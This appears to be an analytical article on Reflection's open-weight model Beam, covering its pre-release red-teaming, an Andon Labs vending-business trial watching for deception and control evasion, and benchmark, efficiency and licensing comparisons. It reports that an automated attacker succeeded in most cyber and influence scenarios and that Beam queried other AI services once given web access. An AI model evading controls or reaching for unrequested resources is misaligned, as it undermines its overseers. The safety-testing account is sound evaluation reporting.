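Contractors from the data companies Handshake and Mercor spent 1,500 hours trying to make Beam and earlier versions of its safety model misbehave, and Reflection's staff made more than 2,000 further attempts. Two specialist firms also tested Beam before its release. Irregular, which evaluates cybersecurity risks, found that Beam succeeded at between 43% and 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer operations. It concluded that Beam did not materially change the threat.

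Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal. Individual attempts rarely worked. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical weapons scenarios, but in most scenarios in the other areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations. For an open-weight model, the share of scenarios with at least one success matters more than the success rate of individual attempts, because someone running Beam privately can try as often as they like.

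Outsiders tested Beam, but Reflection commissioned the work and published its own summaries of the results after releasing the weights. It names no government institute among the testers.

In the most unusual test, which was still under way in November, Andon Labs has put Beam in charge of a vending operation in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Andon Labs studies how AI systems behave when they run real businesses. Beam chooses the stock, finds suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers over Slack. Andon Labs caps its spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. The researchers are recording profits, how often humans have to step in, and any attempt by Beam to deceive people, get around its controls or acquire more resources than the business needs. In a second phase, Beam will run a small internal economy in which it can issue its own currency and make loans.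 Some of the other participants may try to exploit it.

The trial may show behaviour that simulations miss, since Beam is less likely to treat a real business as a test. Reflection had not reported any results by November.

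## How Beam compares with Chinese and American open models

On the coding tests that Reflection published, Beam did about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, and clearly worse than the best Chinese models of October. It is further behind on an independent index that also covers science and general knowledge. Reflection counters that Beam needs less computation per task, but outsiders have only begun to check this claim.

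### Reflection's scorecard

Reflection itself tested Beam and published the scores on 5 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rivals' scores came from two outside testers, Artificial Analysis and DataCurve. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | What the model has to do | Beam | Other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
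| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete a job by typing commands into a live computer terminal | 80.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.6, Kimi K3 88.3, GLM-5.2 81.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported bug in a real Python project so that the project's tests pass | 80.9 | Inkling 77.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Complete a more demanding software engineering task | 44.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74.2, GLM-5.2 44.0 |

Beam and GLM-5.2 are roughly level on both tests they share, with gaps of under one point, and different testers may have set the models up differently. *GLM 5*, the model family's page from its developer, Z.ai, also gives GLM-5.2's score as 81.0. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much better than Beam on Terminal-Bench, failing about 9% of the tasks compared with Beam's 20% or so.

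GLM-5.2 was a reasonable model to compare Beam with, but an old one by October. Z.ai published its weights on 16 June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, and AI Beat (2026) says it was reportedly the first open-weight model to pass 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Beam's score would have put it near the top of open models in June. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 by the time Reflection unveiled Beam, as Forlini notes.

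Reflection described Beam as "approaching" Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max on coding and agentic tasks, Constantin reports, which means that Qwen is still ahead.

Beam solved about 16 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than Thinking Machines' Inkling did. Those tasks have been public since 2024, so any recent model's training data may include solutions to them. The result is decent evidence that Beam is at least as good as Inkling at fixing bugs, but it supports little beyond that.

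### The independent index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines several tests into one Intelligence Index. It revises the index every few months, so comparing scores from different versions means little. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 points in April, while AI Beat reports 44 in June under version 4.1.

FutureSearch reports that Beam debuted with a score of 30, tenth among open-weight models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was first with 46. FutureSearch doesn't name the version of the benchmark, but it was probably 4.3, which came out on 7 September according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

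On 27 October, eleven days after Beam's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the index now rests on private questions or withheld answers, so developers have less chance of training on the test. These are the scores of some leading open models, with Beam's for comparison:

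| Model | Developer | Version 5 score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 30.6 | FutureSearch |
| Beam | Reflection | 17.7 | FutureSearch |

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after Artificial Analysis had tested it. FutureSearch still names it the open-weight leader, at 46.5 against Beam's 17.7. That comparison is undated, but it was made after the weights were released, so it reflects the standing in November or early December.

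Beam trailed the leading open model by 16 points in the old version of the tests and by 29 in the new one, although Beam did not get worse. The new tests are harder, and the gap grew partly because the leader is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is newer and stronger than MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Some of the gap probably comes from what the index covers. Reflection built Beam for coding and agentic work, while half of version 5 is science and general questions. In one of the new science tests, an agent carries out research tasks from a terminal. Almost every open model finds this test hard, and most scored under 10%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 13%. Beam also takes only text, so it may lose points on two of the nine tests, which together carry 15% of the weight, because Artificial Analysis includes images in them for models that accept images.

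I would not lean on these excuses too far, because they apply to other models as well.

GLM-5.3 scored 32, and it is only one update after GLM-5.2, which Beam matched at coding. Interconnects points out that a small change in version number can hide a large improvement, so GLM-5.3 may be much better than GLM-5.2. Alternatively, Beam's parity with GLM-5.2 may not extend far beyond coding.

The best closed models are further ahead still. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, and even Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36.

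### Beam and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

In response to a point about DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency, Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Beam's published capability scores are lower, by 10.5 points on Terminal-Bench, 29.8 on DeepSWE and about 14 on version 5 of the index. However, the "1017" in the name of the DeepSeek model tested for the index probably marks an update of 17 October, the day after Antonoglou's interview appeared.

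He may have meant only that Beam uses fewer tokens. But Marshall notes that DeepSeek is missing from Reflection's chart of scores against tokens generated. The chart covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer, an earlier and smaller open model from Meta.

Antonoglou's evidence was a 5 October post by Artificial Analysis, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026). Artificial Analysis wrote that "early indicators" suggested Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models "for its level of intelligence". It was still testing Beam, through access that Reflection had provided, and didn't mention DeepSeek in the post. The comparison was also limited to models of similar ability to Beam, and V4.1 Flash is considerably more able.

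Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost per solved task is roughly the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. On DeepSWE, Beam's success rate is 44.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's is 74.2%. Beam would therefore be cheaper per solved task only if each of its attempts cost less than 60% as much as one by DeepSeek. That is possible, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

### How Reflection estimates computation

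Reflection says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less inference compute, the computation spent when a finished model answers a request. Pogorelec gives the formula:

computation per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × average number of tokens generated

The factor of 2 is there because the model does about one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter for every token. A model therefore uses less computation if it has fewer active parameters, generates fewer tokens, or both.

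Beam needs less computation per token than GLM-5.2 and writes fewer tokens. If GLM-5.2 has kept the 40 billion active parameters of the original GLM-5, each of its tokens takes about 1.7 times as much computation as one of Beam's. For GLM-5.2 to use three to four times as much computation in total, Beam would have to write roughly half as many tokens.

The result depends heavily on GLM-5.2's reasoning setting. According to The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API*, the model generates nearly 85,000 tokens per task at "Max" and half as many at "High", where it scores a few points lower. If Reflection compared Beam with GLM-5.2 at "Max", Beam's advantage over the "High" setting would be only 1.5 to 2 times.

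Reflection calls its figure an approximate comparison of computation and says it does not measure cost. Pogorelec lists what the formula leaves out:

- Reading the prompt. A coding agent may read far more than it writes, and each token it reads takes about as much computation as one it generates.
- Attention, the work of relating tokens to one another. Both developers have tried to reduce it for long texts, Reflection by limiting how far back most of Beam's layers look. Z.ai says a change in GLM-5.2 cuts computation per token 2.9-fold at a length of one million tokens.
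- Serving overhead, such as the time chips spend idle or moving data.

The first omission, the computation used to read the input, can change the ratio a lot. Suppose both models read 200,000 tokens of code, after which GLM-5.2 writes 85,000 tokens and Beam writes 42,000. GLM-5.2 uses about 3.5 times as much computation for writing alone, but only about twice as much when reading is included, because both models had to read the same code. Including the reading would change the ratio much less for a short question with a long chain of reasoning.

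Beam can also pass some computation to other systems. Pogorelec reports that Beam began querying other language models and text-recognition services when Reflection gave it web access. The formula doesn't count the computation those systems do.

Forlini instead reports that Reflection claimed Beam was three to four times more efficient than open models from Western companies. Reflection may have made both comparisons, since its chart includes Western models, but the detailed accounts by Pogorelec and Constantin refer to GLM-5.2.

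### What a finished task costs

Customers usually pay by the token, but a model that charges more per token can still cost less if it uses fewer tokens. In Marshall's example of two imaginary models, the first charges $1 per million tokens and needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, which costs 3 cents. The second charges $2 per million but needs only 10,000, so the same fix costs 2 cents.

This is Reflection's commercial argument for Beam, but the cost of a task also depends on the price per token. On release day, Reflection was still deciding what to charge for its own hosted service, which was free during a public beta, and left partners such as Baseten to set their own prices. Four providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, listed Meta's new open model at $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million generated, but Meta had not published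 how many tokens it uses per task.

Artificial Analysis measures cost per task, which varies widely between models. In its version 5 results, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored three points lower, cost $1.27. Artificial Analysis's announcement includes no such figure for Beam. So far, the only independent support for Reflection's claim is the early remark about token efficiency, which doesn't address cost in dollars.

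### The American rivals

Reflection told Forlini that Beam "advances the frontier for the Western open ecosystem". Ten days later, on 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Marshall reports that, by each company's own scores, neither model matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Muse Spark Open is larger than Beam, with 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active. By Reflection's formula, it uses about 1.8 times as much computation per token. Meta is marketing its model for its capability, while Reflection is marketing Beam for its efficiency, so the two could suit different customers.

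Their licences differ more clearly. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence has no significant commercial restrictions. Meta requires any product built on its model to display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service. The second condition would matter much more to a large cloud provider than to a bank that runs the model for its own staff.

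A permissive licence gives Beam less of an advantage over some other models. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Trinity-Large-Thinking, from the American startup Arcee AI, uses Apache 2.0, according to Data Phoenix. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the model has 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active. Each token therefore takes a little over half as much computation as one of Beam's.

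Arcee called Trinity the strongest open model ever released outside China and compared it with Chinese models such as GLM-5. Beam is probably stronger than Trinity, because it matches GLM-5.2, a much improved successor to GLM-5. Z.ai's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 62.0 to 81.0 between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 alone. But this compares Beam and Trinity only indirectly, through other models.

Reflection's chart of scores against tokens compares Beam with two other American models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the original Inkling. Beam compares less well with Inkling 2 Small, whose weights Thinking Machines had published by early December. Inkling 2 Small scores 30.6 on version 5, 13 points above Beam, which makes it a better choice than Beam for customers who want an American open model and care about general ability.

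### A useful workhorse or a late arrival

In *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) present Beam as another option for Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. The gap between Beam and Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't matter to these buyers, who need a model that is good enough at coding, acceptable to their lawyers and affordable to run all day. Beam is level with June's best open model, and its licence lets them do nearly anything with it.

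Beam was not meant to compete with the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which has more than five times as many parameters. Antonoglou says that models of about Beam's size generate the most tokens on OpenRouter, which suggests that many developers prefer a cheaper model to the best one.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash weakens this defence. Antonoglou himself classes Beam as a "flash" model, and DeepSeek's model, the leading Chinese one in that class, beats it by a wide margin on the coding and agentic tasks that Reflection cares most about. A customer free to use either would choose Beam only if it were much cheaper per attempt.

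FutureSearch takes a harsher view, giving Reflection an 8% chance of having the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index at any time before 2028, down from 11% in an earlier forecast. The forecast is mostly about models Reflection hasn't released yet, and the company has some room to improve, since it says Beam's scores were still rising when reinforcement learning ended. Competitors are improving too, and FutureSearch notes that the top open-weight position has been changing hands every month or two.
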